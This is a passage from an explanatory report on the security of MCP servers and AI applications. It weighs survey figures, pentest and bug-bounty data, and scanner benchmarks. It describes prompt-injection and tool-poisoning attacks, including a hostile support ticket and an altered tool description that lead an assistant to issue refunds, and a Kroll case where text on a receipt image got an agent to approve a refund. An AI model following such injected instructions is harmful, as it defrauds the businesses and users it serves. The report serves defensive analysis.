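The study doesn't cover some important flaws. Padilla didn't try to overload other people's servers, for ethical reasons. The results have no row for insufficient access control, although Corvus has modules for it. Even with those modules, an outside tester with no accounts can't check whether a server shows one customer's orders to another. Padilla also didn't test whether a hostile document could make a host's model misuse a sound tool. The study would not have found the kitchen shop's missing ownership check or its hostile ticket.

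Corvus would probably also miss the change to the courier's tool. It requests the tool list twice, about 30 seconds apart or before and after a tool call, and compares the tools' names and input schemas. But only the description of `track_parcel` changed, months after the employee approved it. Corvus would flag the new wording only if it resembled one of the 47 phrasings.

Padilla also reports that 41.6% of servers disappeared within three days. The third scan found 464 servers, and 193 of them were missing from the fourth. Padilla takes this as a sign that developers put servers online quickly and without a security review. Many servers probably were temporary, but Petrel may also reach different servers on different days. The third scan found more than three times as many servers as the second, although it tried only 13% more addresses. The first two scans found at most 212 servers between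 them, and 151 of those appear in neither of the later scans.

Padilla did all of this work alone and calls for independent replication. Both programs are public, so other researchers can repeat the scans, though many of the servers may no longer be available.

### Do well-known servers have fewer flaws?

Companies often publish official MCP servers for their own products. SonarQube found no vulnerabilities in the 61 official servers that Hasan and colleagues scanned. If official servers were as likely as the others to have a detectable flaw, a scan of 61 would find none only about 1% of the time.

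SonarQube doesn't detect every flaw, though. Akamai, which sells web security services, used an AI-supported program to review about 300 official servers and found vulnerabilities in three, all of which connect to databases.

- The server for Apache Doris checked the text of each database query but not the database name that came with it. An attacker could put SQL commands in the name.
- The server for Apache Pinot accepted network requests without a login. Its only check on a query was that it began with the word `SELECT`, so anyone who could reach the server could read any table. This flaw received the maximum severity score of 10.0.
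- Alibaba's server for its RDS database service had a tool that described how a database was organised, and anyone who could reach the server could call it.

Apache fixed the Doris server about a month after hearing from Akamai. StarTree, which develops the Pinot server, added optional OAuth. This makes the query flaw harder to reach but doesn't remove it. Alibaba decided not to change its server.

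Three out of 300 servers is 1%, but that is a minimum, because Akamai doesn't say that the others were free of flaws. It calls these three "representative samples of a broader problem".

Popularity seems to be a poor guide to security. TrendAI found little difference in the average number of issues between servers with many GitHub stars and servers with few, or between those with and without a directory's verification badge. A badge may show only that someone confirmed who owns the server. However, the averages count unverified AI findings, and popular servers may have more code for an AI reviewer to flag, so the averages don't show that popular servers have as many real flaws as obscure ones.

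Signs of AI-written code, such as emoji and unusually heavy error handling, may be more informative. Oliveira and Fiser found such signs in 29 of the 68 repositories with confirmed flaws (43%), compared with an estimated 20% or more of all repositories. They tried several signs and thresholds and don't say which produced the 43%, so the two percentages may not be comparable.

### Which figure answers which question?

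Anyone quoting a prevalence figure should first decide which question it needs to answer.

| Question | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| How many reachable servers have no login? | 40.6% of 7,973 servers | Zhou and colleagues |
| How many published repositories have an exploitable flaw, apart from a missing login? | Up to 2.3%, or 3.9% if the AI check discarded many real flaws | Recalculated from Oliveira and Fiser |
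| How many new flaws of three types can a program prove by attacking through a model? | 0.27 per 100 repositories | Sun and colleagues |
| How many reportable flaws did one researcher find by testing live servers? | About 16 per 100 servers | Padilla |
| How many servers does an AI reviewer flag for something other than a missing login? | 23% of 9,695 servers | TrendAI |

Some of the gap between these figures comes from disagreement about what counts as a flaw. Suppose a server requires no login and offers a tool that runs any system command it receives. Padilla rates such servers as critical and used tool names and descriptions to count 687 tools of this kind across the 640 confirmed servers. Sun and colleagues don't count them as flaws, because the tools do what their developers intended. Both approaches are reasonable, since a programmer may want a tool like this on their own laptop, but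 on a public address it lets anyone who finds it control the machine.

The surveys disagree most about tool poisoning. Li and Gao found suspicious or vulnerable descriptions in 0.03% of registry entries, Hasan and colleagues in 5.5% of a small sample, and Padilla reports tool poisoning in 11.4% of live servers. Real differences between the samples are unlikely to explain a more than 300-fold gap. The surveys used different scanners, and a scanner can easily mistake a firm but harmless instruction, such as "always call this tool first", for an attack, so none of these figures is a sound estimate of how many servers have hostile descriptions.

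The surveys also provide little information about private servers like the shop's, whose code isn't public. If a scanner had found the shop's server, Zhou and colleagues would have counted it among the 40.6% without a login, but they wouldn't have recorded what a stranger could do there.

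## What do penetration tests and bug bounties for AI applications find?

In the largest published collection of results, penetration testers reported prompt injection more often than any other flaw in AI applications, and they rated about a third of their findings in these applications as high risk. Unlike scans of public code, these tests reach private services like the kitchen shop's. However, the detailed results usually stay with the customer. Outsiders see only the totals published by testing companies, which benefit from alarming totals because they sell the tests.

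### A third of findings, not a third of applications

Cobalt, which sells penetration tests, gave its records to the Cyentia Institute, a research firm, for analysis. The institute's *State of Pentesting Report 2026* (2026) draws on more than 16,500 tests at nearly 3,000 organisations over five years. Testers rated 32% of findings in AI applications as high risk, compared with 12% of findings across all tests. Cobalt's *The AI Pentesting Pulse* (2026) reports that customers had fixed 38.4% of the high-risk AI findings, compared with 77.3% for APIs.

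The 32% is a share of findings, so it doesn't measure how many serious flaws an AI application has. Suppose a test of the shop's assistant produces six findings, two of them high risk, and a test of the shop's main website produces 25, three of them high risk. The assistant has the higher share of high-risk findings (33% against 12%) even though the website has more of them.

Cobalt itself has confused the share of findings that are serious with the share of tests that produce a serious finding. Its *State of LLM Security Report 2025* (2025) correctly gives the same 32% as a share of findings, but its press release that year, *Organizations Fix Less Than Half of All Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (2025), gives it as a share of tests. If every test produced six findings, and 32% of all findings were serious and spread at random, about 90% of tests would include at least one serious finding.

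The share of high-risk findings also depends on what the testers are asked to examine. A customer who orders an AI test may ask them to concentrate on the assistant and ignore minor faults in the website around it. Reporting those faults too would lower the share without making the application any safer.

Cobalt argues that the gap between AI and other software is not a novelty effect, because the ratio has stayed at 2.7 for two years. But its 2025 and 2026 reports probably share much of their data. The 2025 figure covers AI tests from 2022 to early 2025, and the 2026 report pools five years of tests. If the 32% in the 2026 report also covers all five years, both figures include many of the same findings.

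### Prompt injection and the other findings

Cobalt gives a frequency and a "severity" for several types of AI finding. It doesn't define severity, but the numbers are consistent with the share of each type that testers rated high risk. A total of 402 findings would produce almost exactly these percentages. Prompt injection would account for 151 of them (37.6%), and 52 of those 151 would be high risk (34.4%). The rarest type listed, with a frequency of 0.5% and a severity of 50%, would be two findings, one of them high risk.

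On that reading, prompt injection supplies about 40% of all high-risk AI findings:

$$\frac{0.376 \times 0.344}{0.32} \approx 40\%$$

The last column of the table repeats this calculation for the other types. The last row shows the totals minus the named types.

| Type of finding | Share of AI findings | Share of the type rated high risk | Share of all high-risk AI findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 37.6% | 34.4% | 40% |
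| Insecure output handling | 10.2% | 24.4% | 8% |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 6.2% | 28% | 5% |
| Excessive agency | 4% | 37.5% | 5% |
| Insecure plugin design and model theft | 0.5% | 50% | 1% |
| Types that Cobalt doesn't name | about 41% | about 32% | 41% |

If the total is 402, some of these rows contain very few findings. Cobalt calls insecure plugins and model theft "catastrophic when they land", based on perhaps one high-risk finding. Excessive agency would have 16 findings, six of them high risk. The total could also be a multiple of 402, but either way the AI figures are probably based on far fewer findings than readers would expect from the headline figure of 16,500 tests.

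The overall high-risk share depends heavily on how testers rate prompt injection. If the shop's assistant reveals its system prompt, one tester might rate that high risk, while another might see no harm to anyone and rate it low. If Cobalt's testers had rated every prompt injection as medium or lower, the high-risk share for AI applications would fall from 32% to about 19%. That is still above the 12% for all tests, so prompt injection doesn't explain the whole gap.

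### Could an API test have caught the rest?

The unnamed 41% matters to anyone deciding whether an ordinary API test is enough. Cobalt doesn't list these findings, but its results for 2024 give some idea of what they might be. Cobalt reported these as the most common findings in AI tests that year:

| Finding in 2024 | Share of AI findings |
|---|---|
| SQL injection | 19.4% |
| Insecure output handling | 14.5% |
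| Prompt injection | 11.5% |
| Stored cross-site scripting | 9.7% |
| Model denial of service | 5.5% |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 4.2% |
| Overreliance on the model | 2.4% |

SQL injection and stored cross-site scripting, in which a website saves an attacker's code and later shows it to other visitors, made up 29% of the findings. Both are old web flaws that conventional tests look for. Cobalt does not name either among its types for 2026, but they probably account for much of the unnamed group, along with rarer AI flaws such as model denial of service.

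In 2024, a competent web or API test could have found the most common flaw in Cobalt's AI tests, but it would have missed most of the prompt injections, which were the largest group of findings by 2026. The download page for Cobalt's *AI and Pentesting Pulse Report 2026* (2026) therefore overstates the problem when it warns that including AI testing in a web or API programme "misses the attack surface entirely".

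The rise of prompt injection from 11.5% to 37.6% doesn't show that AI applications became three times as vulnerable to it. The 2024 percentages are consistent with a total of only 165 findings, so one application with a few dozen faulty database queries could have made SQL injection the most common finding. Testers may also have become better at prompt injection, or started filing similar findings under a different name. For example, a tester could file the shop's unfiltered HTML as either insecure output handling or cross-site scripting.

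Other testing companies also find prompt injection often, but publish less detail. Kroll's *Uncovering LLM Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes it as a frequent finding in the more than 100 AI assessments the company completed in 2025, but gives no rate. Edgescan's *Prompt Injection Is the New SQL Injection* lists it among the ten most common critical and high-severity findings on companies' internal systems. The announcement also attributes 8% of "complex" critical vulnerabilities to jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to break its own content rules. It doesn't give the number of findings behind either claim or define "complex".

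One of Kroll's cases closely resembles the shop's hostile ticket. A retailer's application read photographs of customers' receipts, checked the purchases and paid refunds automatically, sending doubtful cases to staff. Kroll's testers placed text over the image of an invoice, and the agent approved the refund at once instead of sending it for review. In a healthcare application that used MCP, they got the assistant to produce a personalised health guide containing malicious code, which is similar to the shop's problem with unfiltered HTML.

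### Why customers fix so few AI findings

In Cobalt's *One in Five Experienced an LLM Security Incident in the Last Year*, the company's chief technology officer, Gunter Ollman, mainly blames flaws inside the models, which customers often can't repair. Help Net Security's *Companies keep bolting AI onto their products* (2026) adds two other reasons: few people understand both security and AI, and most AI projects are too new to have settled security procedures.

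Ollman's explanation is only partly convincing for an application like the shop's. The shop can't retrain the model it rents, but it can cap refunds or send large ones to a member of staff. The rules for retesting determine whether either measure counts as a fix.

The age of the findings may also explain part of the gap with APIs. Cobalt has tested language-model applications only since 2022. If most of those tests are recent, customers have had less time to act on the results than on five years of API findings. Comparing findings at the same age, such as by the share fixed within 90 days, would remove this problem.

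The share of high-risk AI findings that customers fixed rose from 21% to 38.4% in a year, while the typical time to fix one rose from 19 days to 36. Cobalt interprets the longer time as a sign of progress, saying that teams have moved on from easy repairs to hard ones. That is plausible, since the measure includes only fixed findings. But the typical time would also rise if teams were taking longer over the same kinds of repair.

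### A 540% rise with no starting number

In a bug bounty programme, a company pays outsiders for flaws they find and report. HackerOne runs such programmes for other companies, and its figures for AI flaws are the most widely quoted. HackerOne (2025) announced that valid reports of prompt injection had risen by 540% in a year. It did not give the number of reports in either year, so the rise could have been from 10 to 64 or from 1,000 to 6,400.

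The number of programmes open to AI reports also grew quickly. HackerOne's *Hacker-Powered Security Report* (2025), which covers July 2024 to June 2025, counts 1,121 programmes that either had AI in scope or received a valid AI report, a rise of 270%. Valid AI reports of all kinds rose by 210%. Dividing the growth in reports by the growth in programmes gives the change per programme:

$$\text{all AI reports: } \frac{3.1}{3.7} \approx 0.84 \qquad\qquad \text{prompt injection: } \frac{6.4}{3.7} \approx 1.73$$

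The average programme therefore received about 16% fewer valid AI reports than a year earlier, but 73% more reports of prompt injection. That increase may reflect extra effort by researchers, because the share of surveyed researchers who work on AI rose from 9% to 19%.

Growth seems to have slowed since then. HackerOne (2026) reports that valid AI reports rose by 222% over two years, to June 2026. If 210 points of that came in the first year, the second year added only about 4%:

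$$\frac{3.22}{3.10} \approx 1.04$$

The definitions may have changed between the reports, though. HackerOne's chief executive, Kara Sprague, says in Help Net Security's *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne’s CEO* (2026) that the number of programmes with AI in scope doubled in two years. If that number had already grown 3.7-fold in the first year, almost half of the programmes must have dropped AI in the second. More likely, the earlier count was broader because it included programmes that had merely received an AI report.

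Changes in labelling may also exaggerate the growth of some flaws. System prompt leakage is the fastest-growing type in the 2026 report, up 557% in two years. The older OWASP list that HackerOne used for its 2025 chart lacked that category, so some of the rise may come from researchers applying a new label to an existing kind of report.

AI tools have made reports easier to write. Sprague says that submissions on bug bounty platforms have grown 2.8-fold since January 2025 and valid reports 1.9-fold, so the valid share has fallen by about a third. *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026) describes how Google stopped accepting reports about product flaws in its open-source programme after invalid AI-written submissions overwhelmed its reviewers. A fall in that programme's count would not indicate a fall in the number of flaws in Google's software.

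### What AI suppliers pay for

Each company decides which flaws its bounty programme accepts, and several large AI suppliers exclude some or all reports of prompt injection.

*How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) announced Google's bug bounty programme for AI flaws in October 2025. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*, the programme covers flaws in which interaction with a language model or other generative AI is an integral part. This scope is similar to the definition of an LLM-in-the-loop vulnerability. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues are out of scope because Google regards them as content problems.

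Despite the exclusion, Google pays for attacks that change a victim's account or leak private data without the user's approval, and a prompt injection can do both. In those cases, the programme would record the harm but might not record that a prompt injection caused it.

OpenAI's bug bounty programme accepts reports of prompt injection if an outsider's text can hijack a victim's agent and make it do something harmful or leak private information (OpenAI, 2026). The attack must work at least half the time. The programme also covers risks from MCP, but not jailbreaks. Its top reward is $7,500, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*.

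Microsoft's bounty programme for its Microsoft 365 Copilot assistant normally pays nothing for prompt injections that affect only the attacker. Microsoft's severity guidelines rate a prompt injection by the security harm it causes. The bounty rules for Microsoft Copilot direct researchers to OpenAI if the flaw is in OpenAI's model.

| Supplier | Prompt injection | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Excluded by name, though some of its effects qualify | Excluded |
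| OpenAI | Accepted if it harms a victim and works at least 50% of the time | Excluded from this programme; separate private campaigns for some harms |
| Microsoft | Normally excluded if it affects only the attacker | Content issues assessed separately |

These rules have practical reasons. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* explains that a jailbreak typically affects only the user's own session, which makes the harm hard to judge. It is also hard to tell whether two jailbreaks are the same flaw, which matters because Google pays only the first person to report a given flaw.

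If the shop used the same rules, it would miss real fraud. An attacker who uses a hostile ticket to get their own order refunded involves no other user, so a rule like Microsoft's, read literally, could exclude the report even though the shop loses money each time. OpenAI's rule would exclude a ticket that works one time in five, although the attacker could keep opening tickets.

Bounty data therefore underrepresents attacks that work only occasionally or harm only the company. HackerOne's totals combine programmes with different rules. About 35% of the AI reports in its 2025 figures concern safety, such as misuse and unreliable output, rather than security, and Google and OpenAI would not pay for some of these.

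Google promises in *Expanding Transparency* to publish reports submitted on or after 1 December 2026 that earn at least $10,000, once it has fixed the flaws. Outsiders will then be able to examine some valuable flaws for themselves, but they won't be able to tell how common each type is, because reports that earn less will stay private.

### How many organisations test their AI applications?

Published figures for how many firms test the security of their AI applications differ because the questions differ. In the survey behind Cobalt's 2025 press release, 95% of firms had run a penetration test on their generative AI applications in the past year. In Cobalt's report on language models, apparently based on the same 450 people, 66% of firms regularly assess the security of such products. Both figures can be true, since a company that tested one application once would count towards the 95%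 but not the 66%. A heading in the report reverses the second result, stating that only a third test regularly.

HackerOne (2026) surveyed more than 300 security leaders early in 2026 and found that 66% of organisations formally test at least 61% of their AI systems. The earlier 66% figure measured something different. HackerOne surveyed only people involved in tracking, managing or testing AI systems at companies with revenue of $250 million or more. Smaller companies with no such staff, like the shop, may well test less.

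HackerOne subtracts the 66% from the 94% of respondents who run more AI systems than a year ago and calls the result a "28-point AI Security Gap". This difference has no clear meaning, because a company can add AI systems and test all of them. By HackerOne's figures, 34% of organisations are below the 61% mark.

Regular testing of language models may have declined. Help Net Security reports that in Cobalt's 2026 survey, the share of organisations with a regular testing programme for them fell slightly, while the share that test in reaction to events rose by about as much. But demand for individual tests is rising. Synack (2026), which like Cobalt sells security testing, carried out 120% more AI and language-model tests in 2025 than in 2024.

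Surveys of security testing in general are bleaker, though they don't measure AI testing. Synack and the research firm Omdia found that large companies test about 32% of their "attack surface", meaning everything an attacker might reach. The Hacker News' *Quality Isn’t The Main Worry About AI Pentesting* (2026) reports a survey of 500 leaders by Intruder, another seller of security tools, in which 96% lacked sufficient testing coverage. Intruder's 55% figure for "AI pentesting" is the share of companies that use AI to carry out tests, not the share that test their AI.

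All these companies profit when customers buy more testing, and both high and low figures can help them sell it. Customers may buy AI tests because 95% suggests that everyone else already pays for them, or because 66% suggests a dangerous gap. The survey questions also leave "test" open to interpretation, so the shop could truthfully count itself among the 95% after a scan that never reached its model.

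HackerOne's platform records provide a rough check that doesn't rely on self-reports. In 2025, 1,121 of the more than 1,950 programmes on the platform, about 57%, had AI in scope or received a valid AI report. The companies running these programmes already invite outsiders to attack their systems, so the share among all companies is probably lower.

None of these surveys gives a separate figure for APIs, and nobody appears to have published one for MCP servers. The closest figure comes from HackerOne, which found that 21% of the researchers it surveyed were developing skills specific to MCP, compared with 82% for prompt injection. That measures the supply of testers, not how many companies have asked for tests of their servers.

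## How well do scanners built for MCP find flaws?

In tests published in 2026, MCP scanners ranged from doing no better than chance to missing only 8% of vulnerable servers. The best result comes from a scanner's own developers, who tested it on the kinds of flaw it was designed to find. Much of the variation also comes from differences in what the scanners examine, since one that reads only tool descriptions may miss a flaw in the server's code.

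### Three designs

The simplest scanners compare tool descriptions with a list of suspicious patterns, such as an instruction to hide something from the user. They need only the server's reply to `tools/list`, so they work even when the server's code is private, but they can't check what a tool does or returns when it runs. Some products also have a language model judge the descriptions. This helps with unfamiliar wording, but the model still receives only the descriptions.

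Other scanners use taint analysis, which traces untrusted data through source code. They report a flaw if a tool's input reaches a dangerous operation without passing an adequate check. *MCP-in-SoS* (2026) uses CodeQL to analyse the code of open-source servers.

The analyzer in *Unsafe by Flow* also traces backwards from what a tool returns to look for content that came from outside the server. In the kitchen shop, it could report that `search_tickets` passes strangers' text to the model, but not whether the model would follow instructions in that text. It couldn't examine the courier's server because the shop doesn't have that server's code.

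The third design is to run the server and send it requests, as Padilla did. MCPSafetyScanner does this with three AI agents. *MCPGuard* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes how the agents probe a server through its own tools, look up related threats and write a report. Probing can demonstrate that a flaw is real, and it works whatever programming language the server is written in. But it misses any flaw that its requests don't trigger.

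### Where patterns work

Pattern matching works better for some flaws than others. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) used 31 patterns to scan the code of 14,353 servers from the official MCP registry, then checked 42 warnings by hand for each of seven types of weakness.

| Type of warning | Correct, out of 42 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A software dependency without a fixed version | 39 | 93% |
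| Passing a caller's login token to another service | 33 | 79% |
| Network access without a login | 30 | 71% |
| Fetching web addresses without checking them | 30 | 71% |
| Careless handling of passwords and keys | 16 | 38% |
| Permissions that are too broad | 10 | 24% |
| Command injection | 7 | 17% |

A missing version number is visible on a single line, but command injection depends on where a value goes and how it is checked along the way, so taint analysis follows the data. Kraishan's overall figure of 56% gives the seven types equal weight, so it isn't the share of the scanner's 4,719 warnings that are correct. The hand-checked results don't include the scanner's eighth type, tool poisoning.

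Kraishan also read 120 files that the scanner had passed and found real problems in two, a miss rate the paper describes as small. If those 120 were typical, the scanner missed problems in about 4,000 of the 248,817 files it scanned, which is almost as many as its total number of warnings. An estimate based on two cases is very rough, and the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 1,200 to 14,500.

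### Cisco's scanner on tampered servers

In *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (September 2026), King, Zhang and colleagues at the University of Georgia and Amazon Web Services tested Cisco's mcp-scanner, an open-source program that reads tool descriptions. They altered the code of 31 real MCP servers to imitate an attacker who had taken over the software, then had an AI agent use the original and altered servers in isolated environments. They counted a session as malicious only if their records showed the attack taking effect.

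Cisco's scanner read the tool lists from 1,907 sessions, and the researchers scored 1,871 of them after excluding some ambiguous cases and a few others. The scanner flagged 116 of the 731 malicious sessions, a recall of 15.9%. It also flagged 16.3% of the other 1,140, which is its false-positive rate. With 1,000 tampered and 1,000 clean cases, those rates would produce these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
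|---|---|---|---|
| Tampered | 159 | 841 | 1,000 |
| Clean | 163 | 837 | 1,000 |
| Total | 322 | 1,678 | 2,000 |

Half of the 2,000 cases have been tampered with, including 159 of the 322 that are flagged (49%) and 841 of the 1,678 that pass (50%). A user therefore learns almost nothing from a warning or a pass, and flagging 16% of the cases at random would work equally well.

The scanner missed attacks partly because its rules look for fixed phrases from published attacks, and the researchers worded similar instructions differently. The larger reason is that 52 of the 82 malicious alterations left the tool list unchanged. Some made a server secretly record requests or read a file of login details during an ordinary task. A scanner that reads only tool descriptions could therefore have detected at most 30 of the 82 (37%), even if it made no mistakes.

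The researchers used only the scanner's ten sets of offline pattern rules, not its model-based analysis, so the result doesn't apply to the full product. The false-positive rate may also overstate the rules' errors. The 1,140 sessions included some in which a server had been tampered with but the attack had no effect, so a justified warning about a hostile description could count as a false alarm. The sessions also came from only 31 servers, so one harmless description that happened to match a rule could have produced a false alarm in every session that used it.

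King and colleagues got far better results from programs that examined what happened during a session, including the files opened, the network connections made and the agent's messages. One program, using XGBoost, a standard machine-learning method, detected 92.2% of the malicious sessions and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the harmless ones. The researchers treat this result as a best case because the program had trained on other sessions with the same kinds of attack.

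Falco, a popular program that monitors Linux servers for suspicious activity, detected every malicious session in the collection. It also flagged every harmless one, because the agent routinely did things that trigger Falco's default rules, such as opening a command line.

### VIPER-MCP and two other scanners

VIPER-MCP, the program used for one of the large surveys of published code, combines taint analysis with probing. Sun and colleagues, who built it, compared it with MCPSafetyScanner and with Cisco's scanner, this time with the model-based analysis turned on. They used 130 servers with known flaws of the kind that taint analysis looks for, 67 from VIPER-MCP's own survey and 63 from public vulnerability records. They also used 130 servers without such flaws; two security experts checked each one and found none.

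| Scanner | Vulnerable servers flagged | Share missed | Harmless servers flagged | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCPSafetyScanner | 47 of 130 | 63.8% | 56 of 130 | 43.1% |
| Cisco's scanner | 35 of 130 | 73.1% | 32 of 130 | 24.6% |
| VIPER-MCP | 120 of 130 | 7.7% | 0 of 130 | 0% |

MCPSafetyScanner flagged more harmless servers than vulnerable ones. It often treated a legitimate ability, such as access to files, as evidence of a break-in, and its requests often failed to reach the faulty code. Cisco's scanner again did little better than chance. Its model judged powerful tools unsafe based on their descriptions and had no access to the code that contained the flaws. This test covered coding mistakes, so it doesn't show how well the full Cisco product detects poisoned descriptions.

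The ten servers that VIPER-MCP missed had flaws outside the three types it looks for. It reports a flaw only when a running attack proves it, which helps explain why it raised no false alarms.

The choice of servers favoured VIPER-MCP, since 67 of the vulnerable ones were in the test only because it had already found them. But even if it found all 67 again, it must also have found at least 53 of the other 63 (84%), which is a fairer estimate of its recall and still high. The researchers also counted a server as "harmless" if it had none of the flaws VIPER-MCP was designed to find, so they would have treated another scanner's correct report of a missing login as a mistake.

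VIPER-MCP's results also depend heavily on the language model it uses. It found the 120 servers with GPT-5.4, while the best combination tested from five other models found 88. With Claude Haiku 4.5 writing and judging the attacks, it never found more than two, because the model refused to help. A company buying a scanner like this should therefore ask which model produced the advertised results.

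### A dangerous capability is not a flaw

Some scanners report what a tool can do, which can look like a list of flaws. Huang, Huang and Milani Fard (2026), in *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities*, tested their program, mcp-sec-audit, on nine deliberately vulnerable servers made by other developers. Its static analysis detected only the two written in Python, because it can't read JavaScript, the language of the other seven. Its dynamic analysis detected all nine by running each server in isolation, sending it hostile inputs and recording the commands, files and network connections it used.

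The program also detected 367 of 491 samples (74.7%) from MCPTox, a collection of tool-poisoning attacks. The researchers didn't test any clean servers, so the false-positive rate is unknown, and a program that flagged everything would have scored perfectly on both tests.

The dynamic analysis also gave five of the nine servers the same risk score, 60.7 out of 100, although their flaws had little in common. One used outdated software packages, for example, and another had a misleading name. The program may have been measuring capabilities that all five shared, which would explain the identical scores. Its labels for the MCPTox samples also mostly describe capabilities. Of the 663 labels, 380 are for capabilities such as writing files or using the network, and only 87 are "prompt injection".

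The scanner rated none of the poisoned samples above medium risk. The researchers suggest that a company could run it automatically and block new code it rates as critical, but that rule would have let every poisoned sample through.

The shop needs `issue_refund`, although its ability to move money is dangerous. Its flaws are that a stranger can call it without logging in and that a hostile ticket can trigger it. `read_order` only looks up an order, so a capability scanner would probably score it low even though it reveals other customers' addresses. A list of capabilities still helps in deciding which tools to test first and which permissions to remove.

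### What server scanners don't examine

Most developers build MCP servers and clients with software kits, and mistakes in a kit can affect every product that uses it. Yang, Bai and Lu (2026), in *Compatibility at a Cost*, used a program that combines code analysis with a language model to check the ten official kits against 275 rules from a 2025 version of the specification. The program reported that the kit omitted the rule in 1,270 of the 2,750 checks (46%). Human reviewers checked samples from each kit and estimated that 86% of the reported omissions were real and that the program found 87% of all omissions.

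Developers seem to have skipped the specification's requirements as often as its options. The program found 275 omissions in 590 checks of the 59 rules that the researchers count as unconditional requirements (47%), and 995 in 2,160 checks of the other rules (46%). This gives little support to the researchers' view that the specification's many optional rules are to blame.

The program labelled 1,265 of the 1,270 omissions as potential security risks, which suggests that its criteria are too loose. The researchers reported 26 omissions to maintainers, who acknowledged 20. Most of the reports were public and left out how an attacker might exploit the omission, so the acknowledgements are better evidence that the kits break the rules than that the omissions are dangerous.

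The Python kit doesn't automatically notify clients when a server's tools change, while the TypeScript kit does. This omission is relevant to the courier's changed tool description. Adding the notice would help with honest servers, but a hostile server can choose not to send it.

The Python kit's client also didn't check which service had issued a login token before attaching it to a request, so if a host connected to two servers, the client could send one server's token to the other. The maintainers gave this report their highest priority and invited the researchers to contribute their tests to a planned set of compliance checks for MCP kits.

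A server scan also doesn't show how a host treats the descriptions it receives. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested seven MCP clients in *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* and found that five didn't check tool descriptions for hostile instructions. Claude Desktop and Cline asked users to approve tool calls, but users had to scroll sideways to see the full values in a request, so they could easily approve one that contained stolen data.

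Attacks can also arrive in material that an agent reads while it works. In 2,068 of the 4,047 sessions that King and colleagues recorded, the instructions came from sources such as a file, a web page or the user, so there was no MCP server to scan. The shop's hostile ticket reaches the agent through an MCP server, but in a tool's result, so a scanner that reads only descriptions would miss it too.

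*MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) compares 13 security tools against 49 types of attack on MCP systems. It counts an attack as covered if a tool is in a position to detect or limit it, without testing whether the tool does. By this measure, eleven of the tools, including Cisco's scanner, cover tool poisoning, but only one covers DNS rebinding. The paper finds the weakest protection in the network connections between MCP programs and in the host.

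### Finding the missing login and the changed description

Probing can reveal that the shop's MCP server doesn't require a login. A tester sends `tools/list` to the server's address without a token and, if the server returns the list, calls `read_order` with the number of a test order to confirm that the tools also run without one. The shop has to supply the address, and the scanner must not use any login the shop has given it for other tests. Scanning the code is less reliable, because the cloud platform in front of the server may require a login, or the code may contain a login check that is turned off.

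A scan on the day the employee approved the courier's tool would have found nothing, because its description was still harmless. The shop needs to save the approved name, description and input schema, and have its host compare them with each new tool list before passing it to the model. This catches any change in wording, including one that matches no known attack. The host should do this check because a server can send different lists to different callers, and a hostile server could send the old description to a separate scanner.

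An employee would then have to read each change, and there could be many. Kraishan found that 40.6% of the 8,900 registry servers with more than one published version had changed something they advertised, such as their description, while keeping the same identifiers. The registry doesn't record tool definitions, so the shop has to keep its own copy of the old wording.

Probing and a comparison with saved descriptions would together find both flaws, and taint analysis would add little to either search. The comparison would still miss the change if a courier altered what `track_parcel` does but not its description. In King and colleagues' study, 52 of the 82 alterations were of this kind.

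## How many attempts does it take before a clean result means anything?

A tester needs 299 attempts at an attack with no successes to rule out a 1% success rate at the usual 95% confidence. Ruling out 0.1% takes 2,995. These numbers hold only if the attempts are independent and resemble what a real attacker would do, and published tests of AI agents suggest that testers can't safely assume either.

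### The arithmetic of failed attempts

Suppose a tester opens a ticket at the kitchen shop that tells the assistant to refund an undamaged kettle, then asks a question that makes the assistant read the ticket, and gets no refund. The model's replies vary, so the same ticket might work next time. A ticket that works one time in ten will fail for nine out of ten testers who try it once.

If each attempt has the same probability p of success and no attempt affects another, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

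$$1-(1-p)^k$$

Here 1 − p is the chance that one attempt fails, and raising it to the power k gives the chance that all k attempts fail. A ticket that works 1% of the time gives an attacker with 100 attempts a 63% chance of at least one refund. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) does the same calculation for 392 attempts and gets 98%. Two suppliers could therefore test the same attack and report 1% and 98%, if one measures the success rate per attempt and the other measures the chance of at least one success in 392 attempts.

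The tester has to work backwards and ask how high p could still be after n failures. The usual answer is the rate at which n failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) traces this "rule of three" to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Kaur works for APIsec, which sells API testing, but the arithmetic is easy to check.

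| Attempts without a success | Upper limit on the success rate | Chance that an attacker with 100 attempts succeeds at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | Almost 100% |
| 10 | 26% | Almost 100% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 95% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 10% |

After 100 clean attempts, the ticket could still have a success rate of 2.95%, which would give an attacker who also makes 100 attempts a 95% chance of getting a refund. To lower the upper limit on the attacker's chance to 5%, the tester would need about 5,800 clean attempts, 58 times as many as the attacker makes. Limiting how many tickets one person can open may be cheaper than that much testing.

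The upper limit is a worst case, and the true rate may be far lower or zero. Kaur argues that clean results are useful as long as people state which rates they rule out. If an attack worked 1% of the time, 520 attempts would all fail only 0.5% of the time, so a clean run of that length is strong evidence against a 1% rate. If the attack worked 0.1% of the time, they would all fail 59% of the time, so the same run is only weak evidence against a 0.1% rate.

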